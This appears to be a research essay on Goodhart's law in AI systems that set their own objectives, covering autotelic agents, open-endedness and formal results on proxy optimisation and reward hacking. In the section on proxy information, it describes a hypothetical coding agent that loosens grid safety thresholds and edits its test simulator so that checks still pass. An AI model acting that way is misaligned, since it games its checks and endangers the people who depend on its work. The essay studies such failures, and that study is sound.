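# Goodhart's Law and Usefulness in AI Systems That Set Their Own Objectives

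## How an AI system comes to set its own objectives

Most AI systems work towards an objective that a person chose for them, such as winning a game, answering a question or fetching a cup. Some systems choose part of the objective themselves. They pick their own goals, break a task into steps they choose, grade their own answers or make up the problems they train on. Engineers build them this way because nobody can list in advance everything that a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or a program looking for new mathematics should learn. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) ask how an agent can be useful at all if it alone decides what to do.

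They judge that a "truly autonomous" agent, which acts without any constraint, including any regard for what people need, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They therefore use a weaker notion, the autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end"). Such an agent generates its own goals and learns to reach them from its own learning signals, but people can still influence which goals it comes up with, for instance by teaching it. Autonomy then comes in degrees, and the important question about any particular system is which parts of its objective people still fix. According to a *Presidential Column* of the Association for Psychological Science, setting new goals is a big part of intelligence, so more intelligence may bring more autonomy whether or not anyone wants it. This is a reason to expect people to fix less of the objective as systems become more intelligent.

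### Policies, rewards, goals and subgoals

A household robot with a camera, an arm and wheels can learn to put toys away through reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. At each moment, the robot is in some state, which includes where it is and where the toys are, and it takes an action. Its policy is the rule that chooses the action based on the current state. After acting, the robot receives a number called a reward, such as one point whenever a toy lands in the toy box. The robot tries different actions, and training adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

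What training maximises is the total over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each reward by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, so that the total from moment $t$ onwards is

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^3\, r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

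where $r_t$ is the reward that the robot receives at moment $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is no greater than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a toy boxed ten steps from now is worth about a third of a toy boxed at once.

The family wants a floor it can walk across. That is the true objective, meaning what the people concerned actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The count of boxed toys is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective. A robot can score very well on this count by emptying the box and filling it again. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once something optimises the proxy.

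A robot with one reward has only one task, so Colas and colleagues give each goal its own reward function. They define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, such as a sentence, a photograph or a list of numbers, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. For "blue cup on the shelf", $z_g$ might be a photograph of the cup in place and $R_g$ a score for how closely the camera's view matches the photograph. A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and the goal as input, so a single policy can serve many goals. A subgoal is an intermediate target on the way to a further goal, such as opening the dishwasher door so that the cup can go in.

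Splitting a goal into a description and a way to judge success is useful because people can supply both parts, one, or neither. In ordinary multi-goal training, engineers supply both. An autotelic agent has to produce the description and judge its own success.

### Five ways to hand over part of the objective

The most direct way to have a robot set its own objectives is to give it an intrinsic reward, which it computes internally from something like surprise or novelty, and let it choose goals that earn that reward. Such a robot might find that it cannot predict how a cushion will land and throw cushions until it can. People chose the reward, the robot's body and the room, but the robot chose the goal of learning how cushions land. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of robot as having a meta-task, to learn as much as possible. They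 place it at the top of a scale of autonomy that begins with systems that only find a strategy for someone else's goal. They concede that this top level is far from what most of robotics needs, since companies build robots for particular purposes, but argue that it suits homes and similar places, where users state tasks vaguely and the surroundings keep changing.

A drive can also be written as a few lines of prose. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen AI coding agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island held twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, only a text file that described them as curious and easily bored. One agent spelled its name in cubes, set up ten cubes as bowling pins, and tested whether a cube thrown in mid-jump flies higher than one thrown from the ground, finding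 that it does. Another spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

People can set the final task and the method for finding subgoals, and let the system choose the subgoals itself. If a family tells a robot to load the dishwasher, the robot works out that it should first open the door and clear the rack. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of the methods for finding subgoals, such as analysing past trajectories, clustering them and looking for anomalies. If nearly every successful run passes through the state "door open", that state is a good candidate. Even when the task is fixed, things that don't help with it can still influence the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a grid world where it needed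 a key to unlock a door, which it did reliably. When the experimenters removed the door, the key no longer had any use, but objects of this kind still systematically swayed the agent's behaviour. Such influences are harder to see in systems that use latent subgoals, which exist only as vectors in an internal representation and which nobody can read directly.

A system can also compute its own reward. Suppose the robot photographs the living room, uses its own language model to judge whether the room looks tidy, and trains on that judgment. People choose the starting model and the word "tidy", but the system decides what counts as tidy in each case, and after enough training those decisions largely determine how it interprets the word. Self-reward requires far less human labelling. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (2025), people chose a value for a language model to adopt, and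 the model then trained on automatically generated data and rewarded its own responses, with no human labels.

A system can also invent its own training problems. One part, the proposer, sets a problem (stack three bowls, then four), and another part, the solver, attempts it. Ideally the problems stay just beyond what the solver can already do. People typically fix the range of possible problems and some check on the answers, and that range can limit what the system learns. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) discusses AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. An automatic procedure favoured the tasks with the most learning potential, but novelty still began to level off after about a month of training.

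The last way an AI system can come to set its own objectives is by accident. Every toy in the robot's training happened to be red, so the robot learned to collect red things, and later it puts a red shoe in the toy box. The reward was correct throughout. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation. People set the reward and the training conditions, but nobody specified the resulting goal, and the robot did not choose it from a set of options. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to evolution, which optimised for reproductive fitness and produced creatures that want sugar.

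### Relevant, intelligible, useful

Whatever the robot learns, it can fail the family in more than one way. A result is relevant if it bears on something people care about, intelligible if they can understand it, and useful if it helps them do or know something they value. By these definitions, every useful result is relevant, but a relevant result may be useless or harmful. Any result may be intelligible or unintelligible, so there are six possible combinations.

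| Relevant | Intelligible | Useful | What the household robot has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | To sort toys into boxes by a rule the family can state |
| Yes | No | Yes | A grip that never drops a wet glass, though nobody can say why it works |
| Yes | Yes | No | To open the child lock on the medicine cupboard |
| Yes | No | No | A heating schedule that nobody can follow and that leaves the house cold |
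| No | Yes | No | To lay forks along the hallway in order of length |
| No | No | No | An arm twitch that keeps its surprise signal high, for reasons nobody can trace |

The second row is the attractive one for anyone hoping that machines will find what people missed, and AlphaGo's Move 37, a go move that professionals would almost never have played, is the usual example. The fifth row is probably where a free-roaming robot spends most of its time. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, explain why. They score free exploration by how well it prepares the robot for tasks that arrive later:

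$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a|s,g,\theta)}\, R(g)\right]$$

The aim is to find the controller settings $\theta$ under which the policy $\pi$ earns the most reward, on average, over goals $g$ drawn from all the goals possible in that environment. Including every possible goal is a problem because a family cares about only a small part of what can happen in a house, and a robot that spreads its limited exploration time over everything learns everything shallowly.

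In their simulation, a robot arm sat at a table with three cubes and two boxes. LEXA, an existing system that explores whatever its internal model finds hard to predict, did not start to learn how to pick up a cube and put it in a box. A version that favoured cubes of the colour the user had named did learn this, but did somewhat worse on unrelated tasks. The experiment was small, with three training runs per condition (nine for LEXA), but the results went in the expected direction. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) uses the term "autonomy-alignment problem" for the general difficulty of getting a robot's self-directed learning to serve people's practical aims and stay within their values.

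However, the island experiment shows that an agent can learn something useful without instructions. After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues set the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The agents that had spent their time on bowling and butterflies generally beat agents with no experience of the island. The gain came from their written notes. Deleting the entries on a technique hurt performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. But the researchers chose test goals that suited the island. The island also had nothing to break, so activity for its own sake carries more risk in a house. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) points out more generally that a task an agent is intrinsically motivated to do may be useless or too far from what people asked for.

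### Novel and learnable

Many researchers who build self-directed systems want open-endedness, meaning that a system never stops making discoveries. Hughes and colleagues offer the most exact definition. They call a system open-ended for a given observer if and only if that observer finds the system's sequence of artifacts novel and can learn from it. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as a proof, a design, or a new version of its own policy.

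Call the artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them predicts a later one, $X_T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however hard some future artifact is to predict, a harder one comes after it. The system is learnable if

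$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts can better predict any future one. Television static fails the novelty condition because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because seeing past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system meets both conditions also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs is new to a mouse, but the mouse can't learn from it. An engineering student finds the designs both new and learnable, while a superintelligent alien would understand every design and find none of them new.

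None of this secures relevance, and a toy case shows why. Every morning the household robot tosses a coin and adds one fork to a row in the (very long) hallway, pointing left or right according to the toss. Artifact $X_T$ is the row of $T$ forks. Someone who has seen the first $t$ rows knows $t$ of the forks and must guess the other $T-t$, getting half of them wrong on average. If $\ell$ counts the wrong guesses, then

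$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \frac{T-t}{2}$$

This grows with $T$, so the row is novel, and it shrinks as $t$ grows, so the row is learnable. The robot is therefore an open-ended system, even though it only fills the family's hallway with forks. The definition also doesn't ensure that a system is beneficial. If the coin instead decides which of two belongings the robot smashes each morning, and $X_T$ is the list of breakages so far, the arithmetic is exactly the same.

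In Hughes and colleagues' scheme, the choice of $\ell$ reflects what an observer finds interesting, so an observer with no interest in forks would choose a loss that ignores them. That is a fair answer, but it means that people have to decide what is relevant. It also does not help with the breakages, because $\ell$ measures what someone wants to predict, and a family might very much want to predict what the robot will break next. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the gap, warning that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins a system may get lost in "obscure theorems, useless proteins". They treat the problem of directing such a system without ending its open-endedness as unsolved.

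Other definitions have the same problem. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) require only that a process keep producing, from time to time and forever, something new to an observer. They point out that counting to ever larger numbers would qualify. One of their remedies is an observer who accepts only the "interestingly new", but this mostly shifts the difficulty to defining "interestingly". Sheth and colleagues keep the conditions of novelty and learnability and add separate quantities for harm and for alignment with human values, noting that alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability. They also see novelty as working against safety checks, since the artifacts that people inspected and approved become a poorer guide to later ones.

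The definition of open-endedness does slightly more to ensure intelligibility. If the observer is human, a system is no longer open-ended for them once people can't learn from its output, even if it keeps producing more. But the definition only requires that the observer learn to predict the output, which is less than understanding it, and the observer can be anything, including another machine or the system itself.

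If relevance has to come from outside, people could supply it, but they are slow and expensive. Hughes and colleagues suggest using large language models, which are trained on so much human writing that they may have absorbed what humans find interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They compared five models with 175 people in a game with six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. Players chose which potion to attempt in each of 144 rounds and earned nothing extra for learning a recipe. People explored gradually and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by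 step, or to answer as the student participants, helped only a little. Choosing among six potions is much simpler than choosing goals in a research programme or a kitchen, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the main comparison. But anyone who lets a language model decide what is worth learning is assuming that it will choose much as people would, and the models in this test did not.

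## Why optimising a proxy drives it away from the real aim

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the later wording that most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version makes it clearer that the statistical regularity is what fails. In the household robot's home, the floor has usually been easier to cross on days when more toys were in the box. That correlation arose while nobody was trying to raise the count, and it may not hold once the robot spends all day trying to raise it.

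Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the correlation between a proxy and the real aim. In the mildest, called regressional, choosing the option with the highest score also selects partly for errors that inflate the score. A robot that always practises the skill it seems to be learning fastest will tend to pick one whose progress it has overestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

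Extremal Goodhart happens because very high proxy scores occur in conditions unlike those in which people observed the proxy's correlation with the real aim. If a robot learns that tidy rooms have bare floors and makes bare floors its goal, it will eventually remove the furniture. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of language-model training, describes the same effect. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs of a kind that was rare in its evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

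In causal Goodhart, the optimiser changes the measure, or something that links it to the aim, in a way that breaks the connection between them. For example, a robot learns that the house is quiet when the family is content, sets itself the goal of quiet, and unplugs the doorbell, which doesn't make the family more content. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. If the robot adopts whichever goals earn it praise, the children can teach it to fetch biscuits by praising it when it does. Better measurement would help with the overestimated skill, but it wouldn't stop the robot from unplugging the doorbell, because the robot already measures quiet accurately.

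### The best of a thousand options

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest to put numbers on. Suppose the robot chooses among 1,000 ways of arranging the living room. Each has a true value $V$, but the robot sees only a score

$$U = V + E$$

where $E$ is an error. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). Their sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning arrangement scores about $1.41 \times 3.24 \approx 4.6$. Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

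$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3. A robot that could see $V$ directly would have found an arrangement worth about 3.2.

The robot gets half the value its score indicated, but it still does far better than a random choice, which would be worth 0 on average. Searching longer also continues to improve the result. So a proxy can be worth optimising even when it greatly overstates the real value, which the popular wording of the law obscures.

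Exaggerated scores matter more when some options are harder to judge than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of \$2. The other five lose \$20 each, with a standard deviation of \$100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten, although no estimate is biased. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with an imperfect statement of human values, where an agent that looks for high scores will tend to find the places where the score is too high. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written down the exact conditions for this, and notes that choosing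 by the proxy remains the best strategy in the bell-curve case.

### When large errors are common

The result changes if large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose $E$ instead follows Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar hump in the middle but much thicker tails. For large $x$, the chance of an error above $x$ then shrinks only about as fast as $1/x^3$.

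| Options searched | Error | Winning score | Winner's true value | True value if choosing by $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Normal | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | Normal | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | Heavy-tailed | 14 | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | Heavy-tailed | 140 | 0.035 | 4.9 |

To score 14, an arrangement needs a very high true value, a very large error, or some of both. An error of 14 or more turns up about once in 2,500 draws. A true value of even 7 turns up about once in a trillion. The winner is therefore almost always an ordinary arrangement with a freak error. For large scores,

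$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] \approx \frac{4}{u}$$

so the higher the winning score, the less true value it indicates. (This error also has more spread than the first one, with a variance of 3, but a normal error with that variance would still leave the best of 1,000 with a true value of about 1.6.) As the search gets longer, true value rises at first and then sinks back towards zero, while the score climbs throughout.

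Because the error here is independent of the value, a better arrangement always has a better chance of winning than a worse one, so the winner can't be worse, on average, than a random pick. Heavy-tailed errors alone can make optimisation useless, but for it to do harm, the errors have to depend on the value, for instance because the robot overrates the worst arrangements most.

### Choosing the proxy as well

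So far the robot has only chosen among arrangements, but a system that sets its own objectives also chooses how it is scored. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the robot has ten candidate objectives. Each has a relevance $R$ to what the family wants and an ease $S$, which is how readily the robot can score well on it. $R$ and $S$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 3 respectively. The robot adopts the objective with the highest $R + S$.

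The sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.16$, and the highest of ten standard normal draws averages about 1.54. Relevance supplies one tenth of the variance of the sum, so the chosen objective has an expected relevance of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \times 1.54 \approx 0.5$$

Choosing by relevance alone would give about 1.5. The robot loses two thirds of that, even with no measurement error, because ease varies more than relevance. With 1,000 candidates it would get about 1.0 out of a possible 3.2, so it would still lose two thirds. It then searches for arrangements that score well on the objective it has adopted, which can add all the losses in the table above.

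How closely real systems resemble this depends on how they choose their goals. If people draw up the list of candidates and leave out the irrelevant ones, favouring easy goals can do little damage. But ease may well dominate the choice when the system prefers goals on which it can show quick progress.

### Useless and harmful optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn the role of tails into theorems. They look at the correlation between score and true value among only the top fraction $\alpha$ of options,

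$$\rho_\alpha = \mathrm{corr}(U, V \mid U \text{ in the top } \alpha)$$

and ask what happens as $\alpha$ shrinks. In their terms, Goodhart's law is weak if $\rho_\alpha$ falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if $\rho_\alpha$ becomes negative, so that further selection loses value. With normal value and normal error, the correlation does go to zero, but extremely slowly. With a bounded value and power-law errors (whose tails shrink like $1/x^k$ for some $k$), it becomes negative.

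For such errors they derive a rough limit on how selective to be, $\alpha \approx \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of options picked and $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and aim over all options. A proxy that correlates 0.9 with the aim would be safe only for picking the top 49%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few proxies for anything people care about correlate that closely, but the limit applies to one family of error distributions, and we can infer little from it about a proxy whose errors are better behaved.

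These theorems mostly assume that error is independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and distinguish three forms of the effect. It is benign if the correlation vanishes but the true value still rises to its maximum, as in the bell-curve example. It is weak if the true value stays below a ceiling short of its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. They prove that correlated normal errors remain benign as long as the true value varies more than the error. They also construct a strong case, in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. There, the expected true value of options scoring above $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. A thinner tail therefore makes the value fall faster, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. The outcome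 depends on where the large errors occur as well as on how thick the tail is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which optimising a proxy drives the true value of the selected options to minus infinity, even though the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. This happens because the worst options have the thickest error tails.

They also use a small simulation of a recommendation algorithm to suggest how harmful errors might arise in practice. A simulated user has a fixed underlying preference but gets used to whatever the algorithm shows. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates how strongly the user adapts. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, where the best candidate reached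 56,539. They call the model a toy, but the mechanism is plausible for any system that changes the people or surroundings by which it judges its success.

### Penalties for straying, and the scaling curves

Developers of language models usually try to contain the problem by keeping the trained model close to the one they started with. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

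where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ the original one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first departs from the second. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily departures count. The hope is that the proxy is accurate enough near the starting point.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope fails if the error is heavy-tailed. For any target $M$ and any tolerance $\epsilon$, some policy earns an average proxy reward above $M$ with a divergence below $\epsilon$, while its true value barely changes. Such a policy very rarely produces an output that the proxy hugely overrates. With the $t$-distributed score from above, a policy could shift one output in 100,000 into the range above a million. The average score would rise by at least 10, and the divergence would be only about 0.0003. The penalty for favouring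 such outputs is tiny because the heavy tail makes them just common enough in the original model.

If error and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the result reverses, and relaxing the penalty ($\beta \to 0$) sends the true value to infinity. This can fail without independence, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, value follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero for unusually good or bad options but has a variance of 4 for middling ones. The proxy is unbiased and its error is light-tailed, but selecting hard on the proxy picks middling options, so the true value goes to zero.

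The researchers also examined two open reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. They used them to score 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This was less reassuring than it should have been, because an earlier experiment had already shown true performance falling under optimisation pressure.

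In that experiment, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained proxy reward models and optimised language models against them while tracking a second score as the truth. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, the proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then declined. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that the models were from the GPT-3 generation, so the fitted numbers are history, though the shape of the curves still guides research. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the true score follows roughly

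$$\alpha d - \beta d^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha d - \beta d \log d$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now fitted constants. The first curve is for picking the best of $n$ responses and the second for reinforcement learning. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), which proposes a method for allocating computation in training, adopts both penalty terms. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

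In the bell-curve example, the winner's true value grows almost in a straight line with $d$ and never declines. The decline in the experiment therefore means that the errors of those reward models were not both independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were most likely not independent, because outputs that exploit them also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that the reward models in the experiment may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. The experiment is also limited because its "truth" was a fixed reward model standing in for human judges, so the curves measure how one model departs from another.

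### Whether any proxy is safe

The results on tails concern typical errors. One can also ask for a guarantee that improving the proxy never makes things worse, whatever path training takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy hackable if two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

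where $J$ is the expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Here a proxy can leave rooms out and stay unhackable only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room it counts.

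Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten, and does nothing else, earns an average of 0.1 per day on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot can use every randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies as equal. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state. When neither condition holds, some small change in behaviour raises one reward's sum and lowers the other's.

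For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the proof and extends the theory to world models, the internal simulations in which some agents plan. An agent that tests possible goals in such a model can go wrong even with a perfect reward, because the model may rank two plans in the wrong order. On large sets of policies, such misranking is essentially unavoidable, and restricting the agent to a finite list no longer guarantees a safe alternative. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the misranking stays below a chosen tolerance.

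These theorems show that a bad step exists, but not whether training would ever take it or how much harm it would do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason. Optimising a hackable proxy is not guaranteed to be safe in every case, but the proxy may still work well under moderate pressure.

That makes it important to know when to stop. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues propose early stopping in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and a little geometry is enough to see how a stopping rule can work. Since expected reward is a weighted sum, each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviour. Suppose the true reward and the proxy point at most an angle $\theta$ apart. Early in training, behaviour can move almost straight along the proxy's direction. Later it runs into limits (the robot can't be in two rooms at once)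 and has to slide along them, at some angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. The true reward is certain to keep rising as long as

$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ$$

so training should stop once $\varphi$ reaches $90^\circ - \theta$. The rule needs no knowledge of the true reward except a bound on $\theta$. But that bound can't come from the proxy, and a cautious bound means stopping early and giving up some of the possible gain.

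### How much information a proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a proxy must convey about human preferences before a very capable agent can optimise it safely. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes. A robot with a randomly initialised policy falls over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the performance of these two robots, so an agent causes a catastrophe if people would have been clearly better off with the robot that falls over.

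Let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the proxy. The mutual information $I(r^*; \hat r)$ is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. Their first theorem gives the minimum for avoiding catastrophe:

$$I(r^*; \hat r)\ \geq\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that bounds how well an agent does by maximising an arbitrary reward. The second factor is the divergence between two coin tosses, one with chance $V^\dagger$ of heads and one with chance $\epsilon$, and it grows as good outcomes become harder to reach by luck. The number $p$ is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about any single outcome. If $p$ is tiny, any one good outcome the designer names will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs something like a list of about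 $1/p$ alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. People could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

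The strength of the bound depends on the values used. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p$ of one in a million, the second factor is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. With $p$ at one in a trillion, it needs about 500 gigabytes. The theorem also doesn't require terabytes per outcome, because picking out some good outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is good, ten bits are enough to identify one.

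The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. People do generalise between outcomes, and don't need to be told separately about every way a house could burn down. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and $p$ then becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but their argument covers a special case where all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. If the groups are broad, such as "the house is standing and everyone is well", a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in a good group, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the enormous multiplier would disappear. Whether human values divide into such broad groups is an open question.

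The other main result depends less on these assumptions. Marklund and colleagues call it Goldilocks' Law. Let the agent start from harmless, uninformed behaviour $P_0$ and choose a distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. For any information budget $K > 0$, however small, there is a proxy carrying at most $K$ bits and a level of pressure $\lambda > 0$ at which the agent does better than the best uninformed behaviour. The one condition is that some of the starting policies are, at least sometimes, better than others. It works because a gentle push changes the true value by roughly $\lambda$ times the covariance between proxy and true value among the starting policies. Any positive covariance gives a gain at first, and the damage from extreme behaviour comes only with more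 pressure.

So a poor proxy can be useful for a limited agent and catastrophic for a very capable one. The theorem doesn't provide the right $\lambda$ or the proxy, and the guaranteed gain may be tiny. A robot that rewards itself for surprise receives almost no information about what the family wants. In this framework, it is close to pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it is likely to be harmless only while its abilities are limited.

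### Doubts about the proxy picture

These results all compare a proxy with a true objective, and they tend to conclude that optimising the proxy hard leads to bad outcomes. The philosopher Sven Neth makes the same comparison in *Against Proxy Optimization*, but finds that a well-known argument for this conclusion proves less than it seems to. The argument, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, treats the world as a list of features, only some of which the proxy includes. If every feature uses up shared resources, maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lowest possible values, because the optimiser can always move resources from them to the included ones.

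In Neth's example, the true value of a world is its happiness $x$ plus its beauty $y$, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. The best possible world has both at about 3.3. An optimiser that uses happiness alone as its proxy ends with $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at $x = y = 3$, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the world starts at $x = y = 2$, even though beauty is wiped out.

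Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a technical condition called compactness to show that optimising a proxy causes harm. Neth objects that compactness guarantees harm only if the features the proxy omits can fall low enough, and they may not. Compactness also rules out any measure of true value that has a lower limit, though proxies can plainly fail in those cases too. He proposes a simpler condition, that some omitted feature matters so much that losing it entirely would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Under that condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than before. The condition is plausible for a household or a country, but it needs an argument in each case.

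There may also be no true objective for a proxy to miss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, and that people disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour requires. This would be a serious problem for theorems that need exact numerical values, but Neth's condition needs only a ranking of outcomes, which may have gaps. For example, a family can agree that a burnt-down house is worse than an untidy one even if they can't put a number on either.

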